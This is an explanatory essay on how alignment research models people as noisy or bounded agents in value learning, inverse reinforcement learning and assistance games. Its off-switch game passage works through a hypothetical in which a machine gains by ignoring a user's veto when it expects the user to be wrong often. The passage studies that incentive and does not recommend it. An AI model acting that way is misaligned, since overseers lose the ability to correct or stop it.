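# Humans as weak agents: modelling human preferences in value learning and amplification

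## What it means to treat a person as a weak agent

Much of the theory of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, assumes that a person has real preferences and pursues them badly. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for early work on training AI from human feedback, made this assumption explicit in an essay on learning what users want. He considered it optimistic to assume that researchers can treat a person as an "imperfect rational agent" and then work out which values lie behind the person's flawed choices. If the assumption fails, a plan in which an AI observes its user, infers the user's preferences and tries to satisfy them needs some further idea.

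"Weak agent" is a convenient label for such a person, not a standard term. Researchers write about "boundedly rational agents", "weak experts" and "weak supervisors", and they use these terms for different weaknesses. The difference matters because a method that copes with one weakness can fail on another.

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people want from what they do or say, because people can't simply write their preferences down. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a superintelligent system whose only instruction is to cure cancer. That goal doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping human test subjects, though whoever set it would object to both. Soares discusses value learning as a remedy, and also asks how it could work when the system's operators have poor insight into their own goals.

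### One walk to lunch

An everyday choice can illustrate most of the vocabulary. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) describe Alice, who is crossing a small grid-shaped town to find something to eat. She takes the shortest path towards the Vegetarian Cafe. When the path brings her near a donut shop, she turns left and eats there instead, even though an identical donut shop was slightly closer to where she started.

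Each square Alice might stand on is a state, and each step she might take is an action. Her policy is how likely she would be to take each action in each state. Someone who watches her go to lunch once sees only a small part of it. Her reward function assigns a number to how good each state or action is, and in this field it stands for what she wants. For example, it might give the cafe 2 and the donuts 1. Her planner is the process, rational or not, that turns those numbers into steps. An ideal planner would pick the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards somewhat less than earlier ones.

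Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people who work on reinforcement learning use "value" to mean a numerical estimate of future reward, while in discussions of alignment it means a moral or ethical principle. In "value learning", the word refers to what people care about.

An agent is a system whose behaviour is well described as choosing actions to achieve goals, given its beliefs. This definition depends on how well a description fits, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a sharper test, which is whether the system would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that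 happens to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Alice passes if she would walk another way on hearing that the cafe had moved. Kenton and colleagues treat people as the most typical agents, but they remark that humans may be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and "manipulable like tools in others", so how well the description fits a person can depend on the context.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds a policy that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces it to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell and compares it with a parallel tradition in economics. Researchers in both traditions assume that people act to maximise expected reward, with some allowance for randomness.

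Alice's walk shows why the allowance matters. She should have gone to the cafe if she wanted the cafe, or to the nearer shop if she wanted donuts. Her route was poor in either case, so an observer who assumes that she acts perfectly must attribute an odd preference to her, such as a taste for long walks. The alternative is an error model, which is an assumption about how a person's choices depart from the best choices by their own preferences. Most of the disagreement over weak agents is about which error model to use, where it could come from, and whether anybody needs one.

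### Three senses of "weak"

The simplest error model is noise. Under noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, Alice chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

P(option) ∝ exp(α × value of the option)

The number α measures how reliable she is. At α = 0 she picks at random, and as α grows, her probability of picking the best option approaches 1. If the cafe is worth 2 and the donuts are worth 1, she chooses the cafe 73% of the time at α = 1 and 95% of the time at α = 3. At any α above zero she picks the better option more often, so an observer who watches for enough days will learn which one she prefers.

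Calling a person who fits this formula "weak" may be unfair. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the same formula by assuming that the person always picks the best option but knows things the observer cannot see, such as that it is raining or that the soup ran out. Her choices then look random only to the observer. Both readings yield the same probabilities, so a good fit to the formula does not show that anyone made a mistake.

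A person can also be weak because they are bounded, meaning short of information, memory or the capacity to plan. Bounded people tend to make the same mistakes whenever the same limit applies. Alice may have set out for the cafe without foreseeing that she would want the donuts more once she was close to them. Evans and colleagues call such an agent "Naive", because she assumes that her later self will weigh the options as she does now. In another of their examples, an agent may be heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, add the person who does not yet know what they like, such as someone who samples many film genres before discovering that they like thrillers. A recommender that treats the early choices as settled taste will misjudge this viewer's preferences.

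Researchers often use noise as a stand-in for such limits. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* criticizes standard models of bounded rationality for adding random noise to the best decision when they could simulate a chooser who runs out of computation. The paper instead assumes each person has a hidden computation budget and infers that budget together with the person's goals. Treating a limit as noise does the most harm when the limit affects someone's choices every day. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes daily, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. An observer who assumes noise will see the same choice repeated hundreds of times and conclude that the person strongly prefers smoking, and more data will make the observer more confident.

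In the remaining sense of "weak", a person is weak compared with the AI they supervise. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) is about tasks "beyond human scale", which a single person can neither perform nor understand well enough to judge someone else's performance. Its examples include setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. Even a calm, informed and consistent expert may be unable to grade an AI's work on such tasks.

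A person can have one of these weaknesses without having the others. A chess champion seldom moves at random and plans further ahead than almost anyone, but is still a weak supervisor for a program that has reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. Someone who walks straight to a noodle shop without knowing it is closed makes a mistake out of ignorance rather than noise. A diner who knows the menu by heart but occasionally presses the wrong button on the ordering screen is noisy without being bounded in any significant way. An AI that is better than Alice at everything else may still have to rely on her to learn how much she enjoyed her lunch.

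Even within one activity, the causes of error can be separated. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection (2016)* divides the causes of chess errors into the player's skill, the time available and the difficulty of the position, using data that include about 200 million amateur games from an online server. A strong player with ten seconds left and a novice with an hour can make the same blunder. A record of the moves alone would not distinguish the two players, although more time would help the strong player far more.

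### Copying people and improving on them

An AI that only copies people doesn't need a model of their mistakes. In imitation learning, a program learns what a person tends to do from pairs of situations and actions. Rawat and Rust note that this doesn't require assuming the actions were good. An assistant trained this way on Alice's lunches would order donuts about as often as she eats them.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy (2026)* describes inverse reinforcement learning as a method that recovers a reward function explaining an expert's behaviour, and says that further training can then produce a policy that is optimal for that reward. This is attractive because the new policy does not have to repeat the expert's errors, but someone has to decide which parts of the behaviour were errors.

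Suppose two assistants watch Alice's walk. One treats the turn to the donut shop as the mistake, concludes that she wants the cafe, and next time suggests a route that doesn't pass the donut shop. The other treats the first half of the walk as the mistake, concludes that she wanted donuts, and next time sends her to the nearer donut shop. Both have the same data and could predict her next unassisted walk equally well. This is why Christiano wrote that "the error model isn't an afterthought". He thinks the usual standard in machine learning, that a more accurate model is a better one, gives no guidance here, because perfect accuracy about what a person will do leads to mimicry "and no farther".

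However, imitation can sometimes surpass the people being imitated. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model only on transcripts of chess games and found that it could sometimes outperform every player in its training data. They proved that low-temperature sampling can produce this effect. The technique makes the model play the move it considers most likely instead of reproducing the whole spread of human moves, so it works like a vote among the players. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that the experts' errors must be uncorrelated for this to work. The vote removes blunders that players make in different places, but it preserves a misconception they all share. Imitation can therefore surpass people whose errors are random, and it does so by relying on a simple error model in which the most common choice is the right one. Applied to the regretful smoker,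 the same method would choose smoking, because that is the smoker's most common choice.

Chess is also an easier case for the method because everybody knows what a chess player wants, so anyone can check whether the model has improved on its teachers. Alice's goal is what we are trying to learn, so we can't check the model against it.

The issue already arises in practice, because developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, a reward model learns from people's judgements how to score answers, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. Lambert observes that the procedure assumes that human preferences exist in some form, and that at best it compresses a reward with many dimensions into a single number. That number will reflect the judges' consistent errors as well as their preferences.

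### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How much an AI must know about human error depends on how wide a range of tasks it is meant to help with. Christiano thinks simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains where people behave roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in such a domain. Barnes and colleagues used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Christiano doubts the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company.

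Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* distinguishes two kinds of value learning. In ambitious value learning, the AI learns everything a person wants, including outcomes in the very distant future, and optimises for it directly. If the user died tomorrow, the system could go on pursuing the user's goals. If humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted. Over months and years, it might pursue quite different subgoals from the ones the user would have chosen. In narrow value learning, the AI learns the short-term and instrumental wants a person is acting on now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a software bug without introducing new ones. It corrects only those mistakes the user would recognise as mistakes.

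A narrow assistant could notice that Alice is heading for the cafe and mention the quieter street. If she replies that she fancied a donut today, little harm is done. An ambitious assistant would have to work out how she should, by her own standards, weigh present pleasure against later health in circumstances she has never met. It would also need her views on how to balance her welfare against other people's, and on population ethics, the question of how many beings should exist and what kinds. People are uncertain about these matters and give inconsistent answers to simple questions about them. Christiano suspects that in many of these cases there is no unified "what I want" to find.

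The objection to the narrow version is that it may leave out most of what a very capable AI could offer, since such a system could make much better long-term plans than any a human would think of. Christiano replies that narrow preferences can cover a lot. People want to stay in control of their AI systems, acquire resources and better understand what they want, and an AI could pursue those aims inventively while leaving the final goals open. It could also learn how people prefer to deliberate and help them do so with fewer mistakes. People with good assistants might then form very sophisticated plans of their own. He admits that the connection between narrow value learning and the control of superintelligent systems is poorly understood. The narrow approach also still needs a modest error model, in which the user's own considered judgement decides what counts as a mistake. Like any human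 judgement, it can be noisy, ill-informed or about a question too hard for the user.

### Five positions on the assumption

Researchers have responded to the assumption in five main ways, and some hold more than one view. Evans and colleagues treat people as agents whose limits can be modelled, so that an algorithm can infer their preferences along with the false beliefs and temptations that obscure them. Others hold that no amount of observed behaviour can reveal preferences on its own, a difficulty Christiano called the "easy goal inference problem". Charlie Steiner, in *Humans aren't agents*, denies that people are even weak agents, because no single set of true wants underlies what they do. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei propose to amplify human judgement by giving a person AI assistants and training the AI on what they decide together, so that nobody has to write down a model of human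 error. Critics reply that amplification does not preserve what people want, and that the assisted process may reach decisions the person being assisted would not endorse.

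## The view that people are agents whose limits can be modelled

People infer each other's goals all day and are usually right. A passer-by who sees a neighbour patting her pockets at her front door can tell that she wants her keys, even though she is no closer to getting in. Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, cite evidence that 18-month-old infants offer to help adults after watching their plans fail. The passer-by and the infants both have a rough idea of how people go wrong. Researchers who model human limits think they can write such an idea down precisely enough for a machine to use.

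A description in terms of goals is also far shorter than a mechanical one. An observer could in principle predict the neighbour's behaviour from the state of her nerves and muscles, but nobody has the measurements or the computing power. The five words "She wants to get in" predict that she will try the back door next. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of a network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays well by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while the goal-based description is that it wants to win. For a falling stone, the mechanical description works better, because Newton's laws directly give the parabola it follows, while anyone who says the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain that path.

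A short description can still take a lot of computation to use. Tan and colleagues point out that an observer who assumes perfect planning must work out the best plan for every goal the person might have, which is intractable outside the simplest problems. Modelling a person's limits can reduce this computation, because someone who looks three steps ahead is easier to simulate than someone who looks ahead to the end.

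Most of these models work by running a planner backwards. The researcher writes a program that takes wants and limits as inputs and returns behaviour, then uses Bayes' rule to find which wants and limits would have made the observed behaviour likely:

P(wants, limits | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | wants, limits) × P(wants, limits)

The first factor on the right contains the error model, and the models below differ mainly in what they put there.

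### Noisy rationality

Suppose an observer knows the average utility of a person's choices and nothing else about how the person chooses. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the observer should assume the most random behaviour that fits this average, since anything less random would require an extra assumption. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) uses this principle to predict behaviour from a utility function.

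The derivation is short. The entropy of a set of choice probabilities is −Σ P(a) ln P(a). The observer maximises it under two constraints: the probabilities add up to 1, and the average utility Σ P(a)U(a) equals the known figure. With a multiplier for each constraint, λ and β, the maximum lies where

−ln P(a) − 1 + λ + βU(a) = 0

for every action a. So ln P(a) equals βU(a) plus a constant that is the same for all actions, and therefore

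P(a) ∝ exp(βU(a))

This is the noisy rationality formula from Alice's walk to lunch, with β in place of α. If the cafe is worth 2 to her and the donuts 1, the probability that she picks the cafe is exp(2β) / (exp(2β) + exp(β)), which simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−β)). This probability is 50% at β = 0. It rises to 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3, as in the earlier example.

Going the other way, from choices to utilities, an observer can take the logarithm of the odds:

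ln(P(cafe) / P(donuts)) = β × (U(cafe) − U(donuts))

The choice shares give us only the left side. If Alice picks the cafe 95% of the time, the product on the right is about 3. She may like the cafe slightly better and choose carefully (a gap of 1 with β = 3), or like it much better and choose carelessly (a gap of 3 with β = 1). MacDermott and colleagues make the same point more generally by noting that doubling every utility and halving β leaves the policy unchanged. Adding a constant to every utility also leaves the policy unchanged.

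This may not matter much for one person. If the log-odds are 3 for the cafe over the donuts and 1.5 for soup over the donuts, then soup lies halfway between the donuts and the cafe for any positive β, and an assistant that only has to choose Alice's lunch needs no more than that. It matters a great deal when an assistant has to weigh two people's preferences against each other. If Alice picks the cafe 95% of the time and her brother picks it 73% of the time, she may care more than he does, or he may just be more careless. A negative β also fits the data if the utility gap is negative too. Alice would then prefer donuts and reliably choose against her own preference. This reading is absurd, but the formula doesn't exclude it, and the same ambiguity underlies an impossibility theorem about inferring preferences from behaviour.

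Under this model, a person's mistakes help an observer infer their preferences. Someone who always picks the best option reveals only which option is best, whereas a noisy chooser's mistakes also show how close the other options are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved versions of both claims for people who are still learning what they like. The first kind of learner they studied has an average loss per choice that shrinks towards zero. An observer who predicts that this learner's last choice was the best one does almost as well as the learner. But no algorithm is guaranteed to recover how much better one option is than another, because for every algorithm there is some learner of this kind for whom its errors don't shrink to zero. The second kind is noisily rational, with estimates that converge on the truth. An observer can recover the sizes of the rewards from how often this learner takes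 each action, provided the observer already knows β and the sum of the rewards.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* illustrates a limitation of the formula with two mazes. In the first, an agent that can reach either a blue star or an orange one goes to the orange one, so it prefers orange. In the second, the orange star is harder to find, though the route to it isn't any longer, and the agent settles for blue. Noisy rationality can't explain the switch, because it makes the probability of an action depend only on how good the action is, not on how hard that was to discover.

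### False beliefs and temptation

Evans and colleagues keep the noise but add two systematic sources of error. The first is false belief. Their agent chooses by expected utility under its own probabilities, so it can walk to the closed noodle shop if it thinks the shop is open.

The second is time-inconsistency, where a person makes plans and later abandons them without learning anything new. Evans and colleagues model it with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of an outcome d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments come 30 days later, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the $110 but switches to the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

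A person's choices depend not only on how they discount the future but also on whether they foresee that their preferences will change. Alice, the Naive agent, does not foresee this. Evans and colleagues also describe Beth, who has similar preferences but is "Sophisticated", meaning she correctly predicts her own future choices. She takes a longer route to the Vegetarian Cafe to avoid passing the donut shop. An observer who assumes that suboptimal choices are random noise would take Beth's detour for a mistake, even though she planned her route more competently than Alice did.

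The algorithm treats the utilities, the beliefs, k, the amount of noise and the type of agent as unknowns and infers them together. From Alice's single walk, it infers that she is either very noisy or Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts. In another test, the agent ate at the donut chain twice and at the cafe once, taking Beth's detour to get there. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe. A model without time-inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred donuts and attributed the detour to noise.

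Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% (plus or minus 7 points) thought the agent preferred the cafe, which is compatible with an even split. The other experiments support the model better. When 120 people who already had evidence that the agent liked the cafe rated explanations of the walks, they rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. Without that evidence, people more often mentioned false beliefs or a plain preference for one shop, and the model ranked the explanations in a similar way. These results show that the algorithm's inferences about Alice resemble people's, but not that either are correct, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for further work.

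### Limits on planning

Alice's error lies in what she wants from moment to moment. A person can also have stable wants and accurate beliefs and still fail because thinking ahead is hard. Tan and colleagues model such a person as a planner whose searches are cut short. The agent draws a random budget, the number of future states it will examine before it stops searching. It searches from its present position, favouring states that look close to the goal, and when the budget runs out it adopts the partial plan that leads to the most promising state it has found. It follows this plan until the plan ends or something unexpected happens, then draws a new budget and searches again.

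The observer's algorithm keeps a collection of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After each new action, it extends the plans that have run out, gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the action, and drops the ones that did badly. In one test, an agent in a maze of locked doors wants a blue gem. It uses its first key on a door that brings it nearer the gem, then gets permanently stuck because it needed to collect two other keys first. The algorithm still infers that the blue gem is the goal, because wanting that gem and not planning far enough ahead would explain the wasted key.

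Tan and colleagues collected judgements from eight people about ten such routes, six of which were poor or failed. Their algorithm's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for a method that assumes noisy rationality. The difference appears when an agent turns back, for example to get a second key. People take this as strong evidence about which gem the agent is after, but under noisy rationality the evidence is weak because a step and its reversal may both be random slips.

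The two methods are closer in accuracy than these correlations suggest. Tan and colleagues also ran a version of the noisy-rational method that was given the agent's whole route in advance when it computed its policies, which would be impossible in real use. Three quarters of the way through the routes, this version identified the right goal more often than the interrupted planner did in all four test domains (80% against 74% in the maze of doors, for example). Much of the practical advantage of modelling the limit therefore comes from saving computation. The test domains also had between 3 and 20 possible goals, while a person could have endless possible goals.

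*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* estimates how much thinking each person or group of people does. Trying every possible thinking budget would normally be too slow, so the paper uses planning methods that improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. One long run then gives the answers for all the shorter budgets too. In an artificial maze, this method predicted 44% of an agent's next moves, compared with 20% for noisy rationality, but the agents in that test planned in the way the model assumed.

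With human data, the gain in prediction nearly disappears. On chess moves, the method scored 44.2%, against 43.8% for the best rival that also searched ahead. In a game where one player describes a colour and another has to pick it out, the method did slightly better than noisy rationality when the researchers grouped players by skill (84.0% against 83.9%) and slightly worse when they grouped rounds by difficulty. The inferred budgets are more impressive than the predictions. In chess, they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, as expected if they measure thinking. However, everyone in the chess data wanted to win. The experiment shows that a model can recover people's limits when their goal is known, but not whether it could recover both when the goal is unknown.

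A critic may worry that each new limit is one more knob to turn until the model fits. Resource rationality, an idea from cognitive science, offers some discipline. It treats the way a person thinks as itself a sensible choice, given that thinking uses up time and effort. Of all the ways of making a decision, the person uses the one with the highest value of

expected utility of the resulting action − cost of the thinking

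Someone who takes the first acceptable phone contract has chosen well, even if they look biased, when another hour of comparison would have saved them only £5 and they value the hour at more than that. Tan and colleagues use this principle to justify making very long searches unlikely in their model. The principle is attractive for value learning because it makes errors predictable. People should err more when thinking takes more effort or the stakes are low, so a careless choice of phone contract is weak evidence of what someone wants, while a careless choice of surgeon would be surprising enough to need another explanation.

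Resource rationality is informative only if there is independent evidence of how much time and effort thinking takes, such as response times or the effect of a deadline. The chess budgets that grow with the time on the clock are evidence of this kind. Without such evidence, an observer can make any choice look efficient by assuming whatever amount of mental effort would justify it, even for the daily cigarette that the smoker regrets.

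### Inferring values from other values

Even a perfect account of human error would leave most of what people want unobserved, because people never have to act on most of their preferences. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in one's bedroom. Hardly anyone has had to act on this preference, but everyone can predict it, even for a stranger. He argues that we can do so because values are connected. People dislike the scorpion because they value their health, just as they take an umbrella because they value staying dry. An AI could therefore infer values from other values as well as from actions.

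He puts this in a formula. The value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o) plus the difference it makes, in the person's own view of the world, to other things they value:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Suppose Miriam rates having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes a vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth −5 − (−20) = 15 to her, even if she doesn't value the injection itself. If she believed she was immune, it would be worth 0. Conversely, an observer who sees her get the vaccine can infer that she wants to avoid the flu.

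De Font-Reaulx thinks researchers have overlooked this because they represent wants with a single utility function, which can represent that Miriam values the vaccine but not why. An assistant with only that information might offer her a second dose she doesn't need. If it also had her reason, it would stop favouring the vaccine if better protection became available.

The proposal extends the weak-agent view to cases where there is no behaviour to observe, and it depends more heavily on the assumption that people are coherent. But plenty of people dread the flu, believe that vaccines work and don't get vaccinated. Inferring one value from another also requires a guess about what the person believes, and a wrong guess affects every inference that follows from it. De Font-Reaulx leaves one difficulty unresolved. If someone values smoking only because they falsely believe it is harmless, the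 formula gives the value they have now, and a second calculation with corrected beliefs gives the value they would have if they knew better. The formula doesn't determine which of the two an assistant should serve.

### Assistance games

In the models so far, a machine watches a person who takes no notice of it. In an assistance game, the person and the machine both choose an action at each step, and both receive the same reward, which depends on the person's goal. Only the person knows the goal, so the machine has to learn it from what the person does.

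Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped to develop assistance games, explained in an interview with Daniel Filan how they differ from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose a robot watches someone get up, wash their face and make coffee. If the robot inferred this person's reward function and adopted it as its own, it would wash its own face and try to drink coffee. In an assistance game, the robot makes the coffee while the person is washing. The person also has a reason to behave differently when the robot is there, because making their goal clear will get them better help later. People already do this with recommender systems when they avoid clicking on something for fear of getting more of it.

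A machine that is uncertain about its user's goal has a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell and co-authors, studies this incentive, which a made-up example can illustrate. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the user. Going ahead is worth 1 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine first lets the user veto the plan, and the user does so exactly when it is bad, the average rises to 5. If the user decides wrongly 20% of the time, the average is still 3.2. At 45% it drops to 0.95, and the machine would do better to ignore the veto. How far such a machine defers therefore depends on how often it expects the user to be wrong.

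The standard version of the game assumes that people know their own reward from the start. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that this assumption was wrong but perhaps useful, like all models. It fails for people who are still discovering their tastes, such as someone choosing between tea and coffee for the first time. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues have studied a variant in which the person learns their preferences through experience and the machine can help them learn.

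He also described a trade-off between information and robustness in how a robot learns a person's preferences. The two could agree on a code in which arbitrary movements stand for detailed preferences. This would convey a lot of information, but if they understood the code differently, there would be no limit to the damage, and the robot might even minimise what the person wanted. Inferring preferences from ordinary behaviour provides less information but is more robust, since it relies only on people mostly doing things they want.

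For years researchers could solve only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) moved to Minecraft, where a player builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the design. There are more than 10^400 possible designs. Placing or removing a block correctly earns +1, and doing so incorrectly earns −1.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant placed was wrong, so it learned to place almost none. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One part of a neural network predicts which block belongs at each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. The system uses both predictions to search through possible sequences of actions. Working with a simulated player, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the player's actions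 from 245 to 179.

The assistant also helped real people, who needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants particularly liked how it responded to corrections. If the assistant had built a wall too high and the player knocked off a block or two, it would remove the rest of the extra blocks.

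The most telling result for the weak-agent view comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, who compared eight models of how people build in order to train an assistant. The model that approximates noisy rationality had finished 96% of a house after five minutes, when real people had finished 42%, and it was the worst of the eight at predicting people's actions. The model they adopted combines planning with imitation of five people's recorded play. It built at close to human speed and predicted human actions far better. The largest assistance game to date therefore uses a model of human error that is partly copied from recorded play, and that describes how people in this game tend to act without explaining why they go wrong. The experiment also made it easy to satisfy the theory's main assumption, that people know their goal, because participants saw the design as a transparent blueprint over the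 game.

Even with an ideal partner, any assistant's performance in such games is limited. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that repeats many times, with a goal that may change from round to round. It gives efficient learning rules for both players under which the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. This is a worst case, and everyday tasks may well be easier. But the guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm too, and to change strategy only rarely so that the assistant can keep up. It also requires the sequence of goals to be fixed in advance. The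 paper shows fundamental limits on learning when an adversary can choose the next goal in response to earlier rounds, which is a concern if assistants influence what their users want.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection. The machine in an assistance game is uncertain which utility function the person has, but it assumes that the person has one. If no utility function describes the person, further observation will only make the machine more confident in a wrong one.

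### Whether agency comes in degrees

One answer to that objection is to test the assumption by measuring how well a goal-based description fits. Orseau and colleagues compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. A "device" reacts to its immediate surroundings by fixed rules, such as turning right at a wall. An "agent" heads for a goal but occasionally takes a wrong step. An observer starts from even odds and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent, given how it moved.

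They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, the device explanation was much more likely. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. In the case most relevant to human weakness, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and the odds in favour of an agent were nearly 100,000 to 1. Simple reactions would hardly ever have reached a balloon that was so hard to get to, so a clumsy pursuit over a long distance gave more evidence of a goal than a perfect one over a short distance.

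In another trial, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then changed its goal. A model that allowed for this change classified the triangle as an agent. A model that assumed a single goal fitted the path worse than the device explanation did, so an observer relying on it would miss the triangle's agency. People often change their minds, so a test of this kind could classify them as devices only because it assumed that agents keep a single goal.

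MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness on a continuous scale. They take a utility function, find the value of β at which noisy rationality best predicts the system's behaviour, and measure how much better this prediction is than random guessing. Consider a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing has −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that wanders at random scores 0. Because the method adjusts β to fit, doubling the utilities doesn't change the score. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because reliably choosing the worst option is as unlikely to happen by accident as reliably choosing the best.

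The alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy defines how capably a system pursues a given utility function by the fraction of randomly drawn policies that would do at least as well. A smaller fraction means a more capable system. If a mouse reaches the cheese by making ten correct left-or-right turns, it scores 10 bits, because only one random route in 1,024 would succeed. To decide which goal a system has, Kosoy weighs this score against the complexity of the utility function, because any behaviour would score highly under a sufficiently contrived function. Human weakness hardly matters on this scale, since someone who takes an inefficient route to the supermarket and forgets an item they needed still does better than almost every random sequence of muscle movements. The definition is far from a practical method, though, because nobody can survey all the policies open to a person.

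Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reply to MacDermott and colleagues that no such measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because the score reflects the fit between a system and the formal model someone chose for it. They add a second mouse to the mouse example, and each mouse watches the other. If one walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the other can't tell which without modelling what the first believes about it. People are in this position most of the time, and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

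Orseau and colleagues accept part of this, since they call their own probabilities subjective and dependent on what the observer already knows. This dependence is harmless if the aim is to predict behaviour, because any description that predicts well will do. It causes more trouble for an assistant that has to act on the goal it infers. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. All three goals predict the same run through the maze, but they call for different help once the cheese is gone.

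## The view that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences

The models in the last section all begin with an assumption about how people go wrong. Christiano used a thought experiment, the easy goal inference problem, to test whether enough data would make this assumption unnecessary. An observer has unlimited computing power and a person's complete policy, a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable account of anything close to what the person wants. Christiano thought this problem was far from solved, and that it would be very hard even if the person were making simple decisions in a toy universe.

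The regretful smoker's table would cover her daily habit, as well as what she would do if the price of cigarettes doubled, if her doctor showed her a bad X-ray, or if a friend asked whether she was happy. It would still not include what she wants.

### What accurate prediction leaves out

A model in which the smoker wants cigarettes and gets them can predict her behaviour exactly as well as one in which she wants to quit and fails, as with the two readings of Alice's walk. More data won't show which model is right, because either can accommodate any new fact about her Friday evenings. If a system trained only to predict her behaviour does her shopping, it will buy cigarettes whenever she would have bought them herself.

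Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to yield good predictors of human behaviour, and he wanted to know what would still be missing. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes one such predictor, Centaur. The researchers collected more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, wrote the experiments out as text, and trained an existing language model to predict each response. Centaur predicted responses better than specialised cognitive models in all but one of the comparisons. Its scores work out to a typical probability of about 64% for the response a person actually gave, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It also predicted well in modified experiments, such as a game about magic carpets when the training data had only included a version about spaceships.

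In a case study, Binz and colleagues looked at people choosing between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. An earlier analysis had favoured the view that people add up the ratings, giving more weight to the more reliable experts. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to identify which choices were predictable, and this guided them to a formula that fitted better than the weighted sum and predicted about as well as Centaur. The formula combines two rules of thumb, counting the good ratings and following the most reliable expert.

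Suppose a shopper passes over a product that three experts liked and buys one that only the most reliable expert liked. The formula can fit this choice, but we can't tell from it whether she carelessly ignored three useful opinions, sensibly saved effort, or cares about that one expert's approval. An assistant shopping for her might buy a different product depending on which explanation is true.

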